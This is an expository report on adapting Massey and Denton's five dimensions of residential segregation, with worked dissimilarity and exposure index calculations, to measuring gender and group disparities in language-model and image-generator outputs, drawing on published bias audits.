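# Massey and Denton's five dimensions of segregation as measures of group disparities in AI outputs

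## The five dimensions and what a segregation index needs

Residential segregation is the degree to which two or more groups live apart in a city. Sociologists measure it with indices, which are formulas that turn counts of residents in each neighbourhood into a single number. In 1988 the American sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton sorted twenty such indices into five dimensions: evenness, exposure, concentration, centralisation and clustering. Researchers still use the scheme. *A comparative, multiscalar, and multidimensional study of residential segregation* (2026), which covers seven European capitals, keeps all five dimensions.

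AI outputs can also separate groups in ways that look something like segregation. A language model may suggest different careers to women and men, and an image generator may draw nearly all engineers as men and nearly all nurses as women. Whether the sociologists' indices can measure these patterns depends on what the indices measure in a city and what data about the city they require.

### How Massey and Denton arrived at five

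In 1955 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Duncan appeared to settle a long-running argument among sociologists about how to measure segregation. They compared the indices then in use and showed that the others added little information to the dissimilarity index, D. D runs from 0, when two groups are distributed identically across a city's neighbourhoods, to 1, when they have no neighbourhood in common. It is easy to compute and to interpret, as the share of a group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix as the whole city. D remained the standard for twenty years, a period Massey calls the "Pax Duncanae" in the encyclopedia entry *Segregation Indices*.

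Agreement on the dissimilarity index (D) ended in 1976, when Charles Cortese, Frank Falk and Jack Cohen published a critique of it. *Revisiting the Dimensions of Residential Segregation* (Sharp, 2011), a master's thesis in statistics, sets out their four objections. They thought a random scatter of households made a better zero point than a perfectly even one. They found that D varied with the minority's share of the population, which made comparisons between cities unreliable, and with the size of the neighbourhoods. They also considered the "share who would have to move" reading misleading, because it leaves out the people who would have to move the other way to fill the vacated homes. Over the next decade sociologists revived old indices and invented new ones, and the field soon had more measures than it could use. In *Reflections on the dimensions of segregation*, Massey (2012) recalls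 that the dispute over the "right" measure left him and Denton "unsure about how to proceed methodologically".

In *The dimensions of residential segregation*, Massey and Denton (1988) stopped looking for one right measure. They argued that segregation varies along several axes, so two indices may give different results for the same city because they measure different things. They defined the five dimensions on conceptual grounds, matched each of the twenty indices to one of them, and then checked the match against 1980 census data. According to Sharp, they computed every index for 60 metropolitan areas and three comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, each against white residents), which gave 180 values per index. They then applied factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few underlying quantities, or factors, that would explain why a larger set of measurements rise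 and fall together. A measurement's loading is the strength of its link to a factor.

Five factors came out, in line with the five dimensions, and Massey and Denton recommended one index for each:

- for evenness, D;
- for exposure, the interaction index or its complement, the isolation index;
- for concentration, the relative concentration index;
- for centralisation, the absolute centralisation index;
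- for clustering, an index of spatial proximity devised by Michael White.

Massey and Denton considered more than loadings in making these choices. One version of the Atkinson index, a measure borrowed from the study of income inequality, had a loading of 0.99 on the evenness factor, against 0.84 for D. They still preferred D because it was simple and sociologists had decades of earlier results to compare it with. Iceland, Weinberg and Steinmetz (2002) later applied the scheme for the US Census Bureau in *Racial and Ethnic Residential Segregation in the United States*. They replaced the recommended relative concentration index with a simpler one called delta, because relative concentration had produced several values below its supposed minimum of −1.

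In Massey and Denton's factor analysis, evenness and exposure accounted for much of the variation between cities and correlated at 0.54, while the other three dimensions accounted for little. Later tests disagree. Massey, White and Phua, in *The dimensions of segregation revisited*, upheld the five dimensions with 1990 data, but Johnston, Poulsen and Forrest (2007), in *Ethnic and racial segregation in U.S. metropolitan areas, 1980-2000*, found only two broad ones. These results matter less when the dimensions are applied to AI, because they describe how the indices moved together in American cities, and nobody should expect the same correlations in generated text. The conceptual distinctions between the dimensions could still carry over.

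### The dimensions at street level

Evenness is how similarly two groups are distributed across areal units, the small areas into which a researcher divides a city. If a fifth of the city's residents are Black and the distribution is perfectly even, a fifth of the people in every unit are Black. At the other extreme, each unit is all Black or all white. Evenness doesn't depend on where in the city those units are.

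Exposure is how likely a member of one group is to share a unit with a member of another. Unlike evenness, it depends on group size. If a group makes up 80 per cent of a city and is spread evenly across it, its members still live mostly among each other, and the isolation index (the group's average share of the population in the units where its members live) is 0.8. For a group of 2 per cent that is just as evenly spread, the index is 0.02.

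Clustering is the extent to which the units where a group lives adjoin one another. A dozen all-Black units might form a single district in one city and be scattered like the dark squares on a checkerboard in another. D is the same in both cities, but clustering is much higher in the first.

Concentration is how little of the available space a group occupies. If two groups are the same size and one lives on half as much land as the other, its members are more concentrated, wherever in the city they live. Centralisation is how near a group lives to the centre of the city. It was high for Black Americans in the decades after the Second World War, as they became isolated in old city centres while white residents left for the suburbs. Sharp points to the opposite pattern in developing countries, where squatter settlements surround the city, so a low centralisation score doesn't show that a group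 is well off.

The dimensions are easy to confuse. Sharp illustrates high exposure with four minority tracts scattered among majority ones, and low exposure with the same four tracts grouped in a corner. The drawings differ in clustering, but each tract contains the same people in both, so the isolation index is the same. Anyone applying the terms to AI outputs could make the same mistake, and it would be harder to notice because there is no street map to check against.

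### What a researcher must know beforehand

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Measures of Residential Segregation* lists the inputs to nineteen of the indices. All of them use the number of minority, majority or total residents in each area, and the citywide sums of these numbers. Some also use land areas, distances between areas, or a ranking of areas by distance from the centre. Preparing these inputs takes a good deal of work.

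A segregation index first needs a set of areas. Iceland and colleagues chose census tracts, which typically hold between 2,500 and 8,000 people. They considered whole towns and counties too big, because a move from Park Avenue to Harlem should register even though it stays within New York City. They considered single households too small. Census blocks tend not to cross streets, so a block includes people on its far side whom a resident may never see and leaves out those living opposite. The choice of area can change the score a great deal. In an early study of Seattle, which Sharp recounts, the sociologist Julius Jahn obtained a segregation score of 0.17 with tracts and 0.63 with blocks. *Do measures matter?* points out that treating a tract as a neighbourhood also assumes that everyone in it has the same experience of diversity and that its edges approximate real social boundaries.

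The indices also require each resident to live in exactly one area and to have a known group. In a census people report their own race, which settles the group in most cases. But in the 2000 census 6.8 million Americans, 2.4 per cent of the population, reported more than one race. Iceland and colleagues counted a person who reported both Black and Asian, for example, in both groups, and they used non-Hispanic white residents as the reference group for every comparison.

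A segregation index also needs population totals, and it treats the census count as a city's fixed population. The census counts a real population, but imperfectly. The 1990 census missed an estimated 5.5 per cent of Black residents and 1.1 per cent of everyone else. Iceland and colleagues did not know how much this undercount affected the indices.

Evenness and exposure need nothing further, but the other three dimensions need spatial data. Clustering requires the distances between areas, concentration requires their land areas, and centralisation requires land areas and a centre. Even in cities, the centre has become hard to locate. The Census Bureau came to regard the traditional business district as an outmoded choice because jobs and shops had spread out, and it offered distance from the population's midpoint as an alternative. *Wandering in cities* (2015) calls the notion of a centre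 meaningless in large cities with several centres.

### Treatment and representation

We might want to measure two things in an AI model's outputs, treatment and representation. Treatment is the decisions or advice the model gives to people of different groups, such as whom it shortlists for a job, what salary it tells an applicant to ask for, or which neighbourhood it recommends to a family. Representation is how groups appear in the text and images the model generates, such as who is the surgeon in a story and who is the cleaner.

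A model might treat groups equally but represent them unequally, for example by giving men and women identical salary advice while drawing every engineer as a man. Treatment and representation also differ in who gets counted. For treatment, these are the recipients, either real people or fictional ones in cases a researcher writes, and their group is part of the input. For representation, the "residents" exist only in the output, so somebody has to look at a generated face or read a generated name and decide which group it belongs to. The benchmark, meaning the distribution with which outputs are compared, is also harder to agree on for representation. Equal cases should presumably get equal treatment, but people disagree about whether half of all generated engineers should be women or only the share that labour statistics report.

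Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019) applied Massey and Denton's dimensions to decision models in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*. They trained models to predict students' grades, then simulated students who copied the habits and circumstances of better-graded peers whenever the gain outweighed the effort. They measured how separated male and female students were before and after these changes, using three of the dimensions and leaving out exposure and concentration. They noted that the data have no ready-made neighbourhoods, that each person is described by many features rather than the two coordinates that locate a home, and that it is unclear how to define distance.

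For evenness, they replaced neighbourhoods with "focal points", sets of qualifications that at least one student had copied, and assigned each student to the nearest one. For clustering, they treated every student as a neighbourhood of one and defined the distance between two students as the effort it would take to get from one's position to the other's. For centralisation, they used the share of the minority group with above-average predicted grades. This reverses the meaning of the term, because being central in an American city of the 1980s often meant living in a declining district, while here it means having above-average predicted grades.

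However, Heidari and colleagues measured the qualifications of people who respond to a model. These are a consequence of treatment, not a property of the outputs themselves, and they have no bearing on representation. They also caution that segregation, as they measure it, does not always imply unfairness, since groups may willingly specialise in different things. Iceland and colleagues make a similar point about cities, where an index gives no information about the causes of a pattern or the harm it does.

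### From the city to the output

Evenness and exposure are the easier dimensions to apply to AI outputs because they don't depend on geography. Massey notes that D and the exposure indices also suit other kinds of segregation, such as the segregation of men and women across occupations. The same arithmetic works for the people a model draws in those occupations.

The other three dimensions need a substitute for the map, usually an embedding. This is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model assigns to a text or image so that similar items lie close together. The embedding of "a surgeon at work" should lie near that of "a doctor in a hospital" and far from that of "a fishing boat at dawn". A researcher can compute the distance between two outputs from their embeddings, much as one computes the distance between two tracts from their coordinates. Unlike distances in a city,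 which every surveyor will agree on, these distances depend on the embedding model. One model may place two texts close together while another places them far apart. An embedding also has no parcels of land or city centre. Someone has to choose a centre, and one option is the default output, which the AI system being studied produces when the prompt names no demographic group.

The table below pairs each element of the city with its candidate counterparts. "Output unit" means whatever takes the place of an areal unit. The two marked entries come from Heidari and colleagues, and the others are this report's proposals.

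| In the city | In treatment | In representation |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | A person, real or invented, whose case goes to the model | A person shown or described in an output |
| Group, as reported in the census | The group that the prompt states or signals, for instance by a first name | The group that a viewer or a classifier assigns (doubtful) |
| Areal unit | Output unit: a decision or a type of advice | Output unit: an occupation, a prompt or a single image |
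| Living in exactly one unit | Receiving one decision (doubtful when the model offers several suggestions) | Appearing in one image (doubtful for a character with several roles) |
| Sharing a neighbourhood | Receiving the same decision (doubtful: the recipients never meet) | Appearing in the same image or story |
| Total population | All the cases submitted (doubtful) | All the people generated (doubtful) |
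| Distance between units | Effort needed to get from one set of qualifications to another (Heidari and colleagues); distance between answers in an embedding (doubtful) | Distance between texts or images in an embedding (doubtful) |
| Land area | No clear counterpart | The range of content that the outputs span in an embedding (doubtful) |
| City centre | Above-average predictions (Heidari and colleagues); the answer given when no group is named (doubtful) | The default output (doubtful) |
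| Moving house | A different decision for the same person (doubtful) | The same figure in a different role (doubtful) |

The entry for total population is one of the doubtful ones, and it can invalidate a measurement by itself. A census counts an existing population, whereas an auditor decides how many images to generate. Massey warns that chance inflates D when a group has few members relative to the number of units. If a generator picks the sex of each figure by a fair coin toss, and an auditor requests one portrait for each of fifty occupations, every occupation will be entirely male or entirely female. D will almost certainly equal 1, the value for complete segregation, even though the generator has no bias.

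## Evenness: how groups are spread over occupations and decisions

The dissimilarity index, the standard index of evenness, has the formula

D = ½ Σ |x_i/X − y_i/Y|

For women and men across occupations, x_i is the number of women in occupation i, X is the number of women in all occupations, and y_i and Y are the same counts for men. The formula compares the share of all women who are in occupation i, x_i/X, with the share of all men who are there, y_i/Y. The vertical bars make negative differences positive, and Σ adds up the differences over all occupations. Halving the sum keeps the maximum at 1, because the total difference in occupations where women's share is larger equals the total in occupations where men's share is larger, so the sum counts the same amount twice.

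### An example with four occupations

Suppose a model writes 100 personas (short profiles of invented people) for each of four occupations. Women make up 90 of the nurses, 70 of the teachers, 30 of the doctors and 10 of the engineers.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of all women | Share of all men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 70 | 30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
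| Doctor | 30 | 70 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Engineer | 10 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Half of 1.20 is 0.60, so D = 0.60.

On the usual reading, 60 per cent of the women (120 of 200) would have to move, 80 from nursing and 40 from teaching. But that would leave 20 nurses and 180 engineers, when the auditor asked for 100 of each. If the occupation sizes are held fixed, 60 women and 60 men would have to swap places instead. Since personas can't move, a more natural reading is that the model would have to change the gender of 120 of its 400 personas to give every occupation the same mix.

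If every woman became a man and every man a woman, 90 of the engineers but only 10 of the nurses would be women. The four differences would be the same size and D would still be 0.60, because D doesn't measure their direction. If an auditor published only D, readers couldn't tell whether the model repeats a familiar stereotype or reverses it.

D also doesn't depend on how common women are overall, because it measures only how strongly the model sorts women and men into different occupations. If a model made 10 of every 100 personas women in each of the four occupations, each occupation would contain a quarter of the women and a quarter of the men, so D would be 0.

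### What the other evenness indices add

Three other indices use the same counts but weight them differently. The Gini index compares the proportions of women in every pair of units and expresses the average gap as a fraction of the largest possible one. For the four occupations it is 0.70. The entropy index uses entropy as a measure of mixing, which is highest when the groups are equal in number and zero when only one is present. The index is the average amount by which the units' entropy falls short of the whole population's, and here it is 0.32.

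The Atkinson index has a parameter that the researcher sets between 0 and 1. Values below 0.5 give more weight to units where the group is scarce, and values above 0.5 give more weight to units where it is plentiful. An auditor who worried more about women's absence from engineering than about their numbers in nursing would choose a low value. With the parameter at 0.5, the index is 0.43 for the example. None of the three indices solves the problem of direction, because each keeps its value when the women and the men in the example are swapped.

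In 1985 the sociologists David James and Karl Taeuber proposed four criteria for a good segregation index. Taylor, Gorard and Fitz (2000), in *A re-examination of segregation indices in terms of compositional invariance*, list them, and they translate readily to personas:

- size invariance: ten times as many personas in the same proportions give the same value;
- organisational equivalence: dividing the nurses into two job titles with the same mix of women and men makes no difference;
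- the principle of transfers: the index responds when people move from one unit to another;
- composition invariance: the index doesn't change when a group grows or shrinks by the same factor in every unit.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau, only the Gini and Atkinson indices meet all four criteria. Whether D meets the third depends on the wording. Taylor and colleagues require only that one person's move can affect the index, a requirement D satisfies. The stricter version in *Segregation Indices* requires segregation to fall whenever members of a minority move to a unit where they form a smaller proportion. D fails this test because it changes only when people move between a unit above the overall proportion and one below it. If ten women in the example go from nursing to teaching and ten men go the other way, both occupations become 80 per cent female. D stays at 0.60, while the Gini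 index falls from 0.70 to 0.65.

The entropy index fails the criterion of composition invariance because it changes with the groups' relative sizes. If only one woman in ten remains in each occupation and the number of men stays the same, the index drops from 0.32 to 0.27, while the dissimilarity index D remains 0.60.

Taylor and colleagues show that D is less stable than its reputation suggests when group composition changes, which matters a great deal in audits of AI. D ignores a change in the number of women only if the number of men stays the same. In many audits both numbers change, because the auditor requests a fixed number of personas per occupation and fewer women means more men. Suppose the model halves the number of women in each occupation, to 45, 35, 15 and 5, and fills the other places with men. The women are distributed over the occupations exactly as before, but D falls from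 0.60 to 0.40.

Taylor and colleagues prefer an index, S, that compares a group with everyone instead of with the other group. For women, S is 0.30 in both cases. For men, it is 0.30 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, so S has the drawback that it can differ between the two groups. D has only one value for any pair of groups and remains the usual choice.

### Decisions: which applicant gets the interview

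Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, computed D on hiring recommendations, so theirs is a study of treatment. They submitted each of 332,044 English-language ads from an Indian government job portal to six open models of modest size, all released in 2024. The prompt described two applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X, with the same skills and background, and told the model to choose one for an interview. They then matched every ad to the nearest of the 867 occupations in the detailed US classification, which serve as the output units. In the formula, x_i is the number of ads in occupation i for which the model chose Ms. X, and y_i is the number for which it chose Mr. X.

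Women's share of callbacks ranged from 1.4 per cent for Ministral to 87.3 per cent for Gemma, and D ranged from 8 to 50 per cent. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi applied a statistical adjustment that gave women half the callbacks from every model, the range of D narrowed to between 21 and 38 per cent. The table gives their figures in per cent. The last two columns use the adjustment, first at each model's original callback rate and then at an even split.

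| Model | Callbacks to women, Mr. X named first | Callbacks to women, Ms. X named first | D, answers as given | D, adjusted, original callback rate | D, adjusted, half to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4 | 99.9 | 50 | 48 | 33 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 16 | 26 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 8 | 24 | 25 |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 32 | 19 | 21 |
| Llama 3 | 73.2 | 99.5 | 11 | 30 | 32 |
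| Gemma 2 | 87.3 | 99.2 | 37 | 32 | 38 |

The adjustment uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to "Ms." and "Mr." before it writes either one. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi counted an ad as a callback for Ms. X whenever the probability of "Ms." exceeded a threshold, regardless of the model's written answer. They could then raise or lower the threshold until women received half the callbacks.

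They did this for two reasons. First, callback rates range from 1.4 to 87.3 per cent, which makes the models hard to compare, and because each ad goes to either Mr. X or Ms. X, D changes with the callback rate in the way Taylor and colleagues describe. Ministral is the worst case. It chose a woman for only about 4,600 ads, mostly when the employer had explicitly asked for one, so its raw D of 50 per cent probably reflects which Indian employers ask for women as much as any stereotype in the model. Second, the written answers follow the probabilities more closely in some models than in others, so similar probabilities can produce different values of D.

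But the adjustment makes two changes at once. It replaces the model's answers with probabilities, and it equalises the callback rates. The table shows the effect of each. For Llama 3.1, using probabilities triples D from 8 to 24 per cent, and equalising the callback rates adds only one more point. An employer who used this model's answers would see a D of 8 per cent rather than 25.

A threshold can also magnify a small preference. Suppose a model gives Ms. X a probability of 0.52 for every nursing ad and 0.48 for every engineering ad, and there are equal numbers of each ad. If the model samples its answers from those probabilities, D is about 0.04. With a threshold of 0.50, every nursing callback goes to a woman and every engineering callback to a man, so D is 1. The adjusted figures are best read as measuring how consistently a model ranks some occupations as more suitable for women, however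 slight its preference in any one case.

The adjustment hides the overall preference for one gender. D can also measure that preference if the units are the two possible decisions, callback and no callback, instead of occupations. D then equals the difference between the women's callback rate and the men's, which algorithmic fairness researchers call the demographic parity difference. Calculated from the published rates, it is 97 per cent for Ministral, 46 for Llama 3 and 18 for Llama 3.1. After the adjustment it is zero for all of them by construction. The same answers from Llama 3 give a D of 46 per cent over decisions and 11 per cent over occupations, so an auditor has to specify which is meant.

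Some of the overall preference reflects the order in which candidates are named, not their gender. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi named Ms. X before Mr. X, Ministral's callback rate for women rose from 1.4 to 99.9 per cent. It nearly always picks the candidate named first, so averaged over both orders it chooses men and women almost equally. Qwen favours men in either order, with callback rates for women of 17 and 20 per cent, so in its case the adjustment removes a real disadvantage for women.

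Models with nearly the same D can differ in whether they sort women into better-paid or worse-paid jobs. At an even split of callbacks, D is 33 per cent for Ministral and 32 per cent for Llama 3. But advertised wages were about 57 per cent lower in the jobs for which Ministral chose women than in those for which it chose men, while with Llama 3 they were about 16 per cent higher (both converted from the logarithmic differences that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi report).

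Refusals complicate D further, because it includes only the ads for which the model made a choice. Llama 3.1 declined about 6 per cent of the time. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi instructed it to adopt a disagreeable personality, it declined 64 per cent of the time, often on the ground that choosing by gender would be discriminatory, and D at an even split fell from 25 to 14 per cent. They consider their figures for such cases an upper bound, because a refusal favours neither applicant. D depends on the prompt as well as the model, and other personalities moved Llama 3.1's D to values between 4.5 per cent (careless) and 35 per cent (conscientious).

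### Representation: who appears in which role

An auditor can study representation by fixing the gender and letting the model choose the occupation, or the other way round. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fixes the gender, using names that imply one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, made 95.2 per cent of the men engineers. Among the women, 22.2 per cent were engineers, slightly more were teachers, and 21.4 per cent were executives. Even without the full list of occupations, these figures place D between 0.73 and 0.78, because the gap for engineers contributes 0.73 and the 4.8 per cent of men in other jobs can add at most 0.05.

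Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, fixed the occupation instead. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium to generate profiles of people in 41 occupations in the United States. Each profile had seven fields, including a name, a gender, a salary and a short biography. The prompt contained no instruction about diversity, and they sent each request separately so that a model couldn't adjust one profile to balance the previous one. They used 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics as a benchmark.

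They report more than 1.5 million profiles, but their stated sample sizes add up to about 1.27 million. Three models each wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation and DeepSeek wrote 1,000, for a total of 31,000 per occupation. The discrepancy has little effect on the results because even 1,000 profiles are plenty to estimate the share of women in one occupation.

The models usually gave profiles for the same occupation the same gender. Van der Linden and colleagues measured this with entropy, which for two genders ranges from 0, when everyone has the same gender, to 1, when the split is even. In the median occupation of the 41, 36 per cent of real workers are women, which gives an entropy of 0.94. The generated profiles had far lower entropy than the workforce. A user who requests one engineer at a time might never notice, but someone who fills a database or a training set with such profiles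 will get occupations that are nearly all male or nearly all female.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, about one in six, the majority gender in the model's outputs was the minority in the actual workforce. Relative to the workforce, women were most overrepresented among engineers, software developers, authors and biologists, and men among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

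D is a poor measure for outputs like these. If every occupation is entirely male or entirely female, and both genders appear somewhere, D equals 1 regardless of which occupations are male and which are female. A model that made all its engineers women and all its nurses men would score the same as one that did the opposite. D would correctly show that the model sorts people far more sharply than the labour market does, but the 27 reversals would not affect it.

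Occupations are only one possible output unit. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs, all starting from a gender-neutral phrase such as "a person". Five image generators each drew 200 pictures per prompt. Girrbach and colleagues discarded pictures with no recognisable person or with both men and women, which left about 2.3 million, and then calculated the share showing women for each prompt.

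Women appeared in 88 per cent of the pictures of baby care and 85 per cent of those of crafts, but in only 3 per cent for lawn mowing and 2 per cent for football. The dissimilarity index (D) could summarise this unevenness across activities. For places, however, the main finding was that men predominated almost everywhere, apart from a few settings such as schools and childcare. If a generator drew men in 85 per cent of its pictures of every place, D would be 0, because the proportion of men would not vary between places.

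### Separating a shift from an exaggeration

Van der Linden and colleagues divide the difference between a model's outputs and the workforce into two parts. A shift raises or lowers a group's share across all occupations. An exaggeration widens the differences between occupations, so that mostly male occupations become more male and mostly female ones more female.

The four occupations illustrate the difference. Suppose women make up 80 per cent of nurses, 60 per cent of teachers, 40 per cent of doctors and 20 per cent of engineers in the real workforce. The table compares this workforce with the model from the earlier example, its mirror image, and a third model that halves the odds of a persona being a woman in every occupation. The last column, explained below, compares women in the outputs with women in the workforce.

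| | Women per 100 nurses, teachers, doctors, engineers | Women overall | D between women and men | D between generated and real women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Exaggeration | 90, 70, 30, 10 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Reversal | 10, 30, 70, 90 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Shift | 67, 43, 25, 11 | 36.5% | 0.40 | 0.06 |

D between women and men rises with the exaggeration, as it should. But it has the same value for the reversal, and it stays at 0.40 under the shift, which removes more than a quarter of the women.

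To estimate the shift and the exaggeration, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve for each model that predicts women's share of its profiles in an occupation from their share of the workforce in that occupation. The curve's height at the median occupation gives the shift, and its steepness gives the exaggeration. GPT-4 raised women's share at the median by 10.7 percentage points, DeepSeek by 9.1 and Mistral by 6.9, while Gemini lowered it by 7.6. On GPT-4's curve, women make up about 4 per cent of the profiles in an occupation where they are 16 per cent of real workers, and about 95 per cent of the profiles where they are 56 per cent of real workers (both calculated from the published coefficients). The curve averages over occupations, and in most of them the profiles are nearly all men or nearly all women.

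The exaggeration is better established than the shift. When van der Linden and colleagues pooled all four models, women's share at the median came out 6.1 points too low, although three of the four models raised it. This is probably because their preferred fitting method gives less weight to occupations far from the curve. With the ordinary method, whose coefficients they also publish, Gemini's shift changes from −7.6 points to about +1, and its exaggeration nearly disappears. The other three models exaggerate under either method.

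Splitting the two parts also changes how to interpret an image audit. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, requested pictures of people in 25 stereotypically male jobs, 25 stereotypically female jobs and 25 neutral jobs. Men appeared in 93.0 per cent of the pictures for the male jobs, 22.5 per cent for the female jobs and 68.3 per cent for the neutral jobs. Contreras concludes that the generators amplify the stereotypes found in labour statistics.

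The pictures of male-dominated jobs were more stereotyped than the United States workforce, in which men hold 81 per cent of those jobs. The pictures of female-dominated jobs were slightly less stereotyped than the workforce, in which men hold 17 per cent of them. In all three categories of job, the pictures showed more men than the workforce contains, which points to a shift towards men combined with some exaggeration in the male-dominated jobs. The dissimilarity index (D), calculated over the three categories from the published percentages, is about 0.54 for the pictures and 0.43 for the workforce. The increase alone would wrongly suggest that the generators had made both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs more stereotyped.

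An auditor who wants to keep D can recover the direction by changing the groups it compares. The last column of the table replaces men with the real female workforce, so D measures how much the distribution of generated women over occupations differs from that of real women. This variant is a proposal, not taken from a published audit. Unlike the usual D, it distinguishes the exaggeration (0.10) from the reversal (0.50). It still misses most of the shift, so the auditor also has to report women's overall share. It also needs a benchmark, and labour statistics reflect past inequities in hiring. Van der Linden and colleagues use these statistics to describe the models' outputs, not as a standard of fairness.

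## Exposure: whether members of different groups appear together

Exposure, unlike evenness, depends on who else is in a group member's unit. Its two basic indices are

interaction = Σ (x_i/X)(y_i/t_i)

isolation = Σ (x_i/X)(x_i/t_i)

The symbols x_i, y_i and X mean the same as in the formula for D, and t_i is the total number of people in occupation i. The interaction index averages men's share of each occupation, and the isolation index averages women's share. Both give more weight to occupations with more women.

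In the example of nurses, teachers, doctors and engineers, women's isolation is 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.70. The average woman is in an occupation that is 70 per cent female. Her interaction with men is 0.30, because the two indices add up to 1 when there are only two groups.

An isolation of 0.70 is hard to interpret without women's overall share, because a large group scores high however evenly it is spread. The correlation ratio corrects for this with the formula (isolation − P)/(1 − P), where P is women's share of all personas. The ratio is 0 when the groups are spread evenly and 1 when they have no unit in common. In the example, P is 0.50, so the ratio is 0.40. This is also the difference between the female share of the average woman's occupation (70 per cent) and that of the average man's (30 per cent).

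Exposure depends on group size because of the term t_i. Suppose the model writes ten times as many men in each occupation and the same number of women. The dissimilarity index, D, stays at 0.60, because it doesn't change when a group grows by the same factor in every occupation. But women's share of each occupation shrinks, and their isolation falls from 0.70 to 0.29. Exposure also becomes unequal, with the average woman's occupation 71 per cent male and the average man's only 7 per cent female. The correlation ratio removes only part of this dependence on size, so it still falls from 0.40 to 0.21.

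### When D is high but the groups share their units

D can be high even when two groups appear together. It equals the share of all women who are in occupations where women are overrepresented, minus the share of all men who are in those same occupations. In the example, these occupations are nursing and teaching, which contain 80 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men, so D is 0.60. Occupations where women are only slightly overrepresented count the same as occupations with no men.

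This matters most when one group is rare. Suppose a model writes 100 personas for each of ten occupations. An ethnic minority makes up 4 of the 100 personas in five occupations and none in the other five. D is 0.51, which would suggest substantial segregation in a city. Yet every minority persona is in an occupation where 96 per cent of the personas belong to the majority.

| | Group's share of all personas | D | Isolation | Correlation ratio |
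|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the four occupations | 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Minority spread over five of ten occupations | 2% | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The same minority, all in one occupation | 2% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Some sociologists use "displacement" for what D measures and "separation" for what the correlation ratio measures. A given D limits the correlation ratio only to a range, from 4P(1 − P)D² to D. When the two groups are the same size and D is 0.60, the range is 0.36 to 0.60. When one group is 2 per cent of the total and D is 0.51, the range is 0.02 to 0.51.

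In many audits a rare group can't come near the upper limit, because the auditor requests the same number of personas for every occupation. Twenty personas can't fill an occupation of 100, so the correlation ratio is only 0.18 even in the extreme case in the last row of the table.

In the hiring audit by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, for example, Ministral chose women for 1.4 per cent of the ads, and its D was 50 per cent. With so few women, the correlation ratio could be as low as 0.01, which would mean that nearly all the women were in occupations where the model overwhelmingly chose men.

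So a high D for a rare group doesn't show that a model keeps the group apart, but it may still be worth reporting. In the second row of the table, the minority is missing from half of the occupations, and a reader couldn't tell this from its isolation or its correlation ratio.

### Sharing an occupation

The calculations so far treat an occupation as something people share, like a neighbourhood, which fits generated personas poorly. Van der Linden and colleagues requested each profile separately, so two of their generated nurses shared only a job title. The isolation index is then another average of women's share of each occupation, and it adds little to a table of those shares.

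The same problem affects most measures of treatment, since two applicants who receive the same advice will probably never meet. Team assignment is an exception. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) had three language models divide classes of 28 invented students among four teams for interface design, core development, database and quality assurance. In one version, the models were given only the students' names, which implied a gender and a nationality. Men's odds of being assigned to core development rather than interface design were about 8 times women's with GPT-4.1, 20 times with DeepSeek V3.2 and more than 100 times with GPT-5.2.

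In another version, each student had skills that suited two of the teams. The models nearly always assigned the student to one of those two. But when the two were core development and interface design, men's odds of being assigned to core development were still 1.4 to 2.8 times women's.

Teammates would work together on a project, so exposure here means nearly what it means in a neighbourhood. With teams as the output units, an instructor could use the interaction index to measure the share of men on the average woman's team. Entezami and colleagues report odds rather than each team's membership, so their results show that the models sort students by gender but don't give the index.

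### Sharing an image or a story

People in the same picture appear together in a more literal sense, but a picture is a very small unit. The standard formula counts each person as her own neighbour, which makes no real difference in a census tract of 4,000 people but a large one in a picture. In a picture of one woman and one man, it puts the woman's interaction with men at 0.5, although her only companion is a man. A woman alone in a picture has an isolation of 1, the same as a woman in an all-female district.

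One solution is to leave out pictures of one person and divide by t_i − 1 instead of t_i, so that the index counts only a person's companions. None of the audits described below calculates an exposure index, and several discard the information needed to calculate one. Girrbach and colleagues removed every picture that contained both a man and a woman, so the interaction index between men and women must be zero in the remaining pictures.

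Audits of stories often have a similar gap. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) covers story openings from ten language models, 75 from each model for each of 106 occupations. The openings averaged nearly 1,400 words, long enough for many characters, but the audit recorded only the main character's gender. It inferred gender from names, partly because it is hard to tell whom "he" or "she" refers to when a story has several characters.

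Entezami and colleagues examined groups. They took 25 prompts from university software engineering courses, such as a request for a picture of an agile team, and generated ten images per prompt with each model, GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. Women were 7 per cent of the people in GPT Image 2's single-person pictures and 46 per cent of those in its group pictures. For Imagen 4, the figures were 16 and 20 per cent (all four calculated from the published counts).

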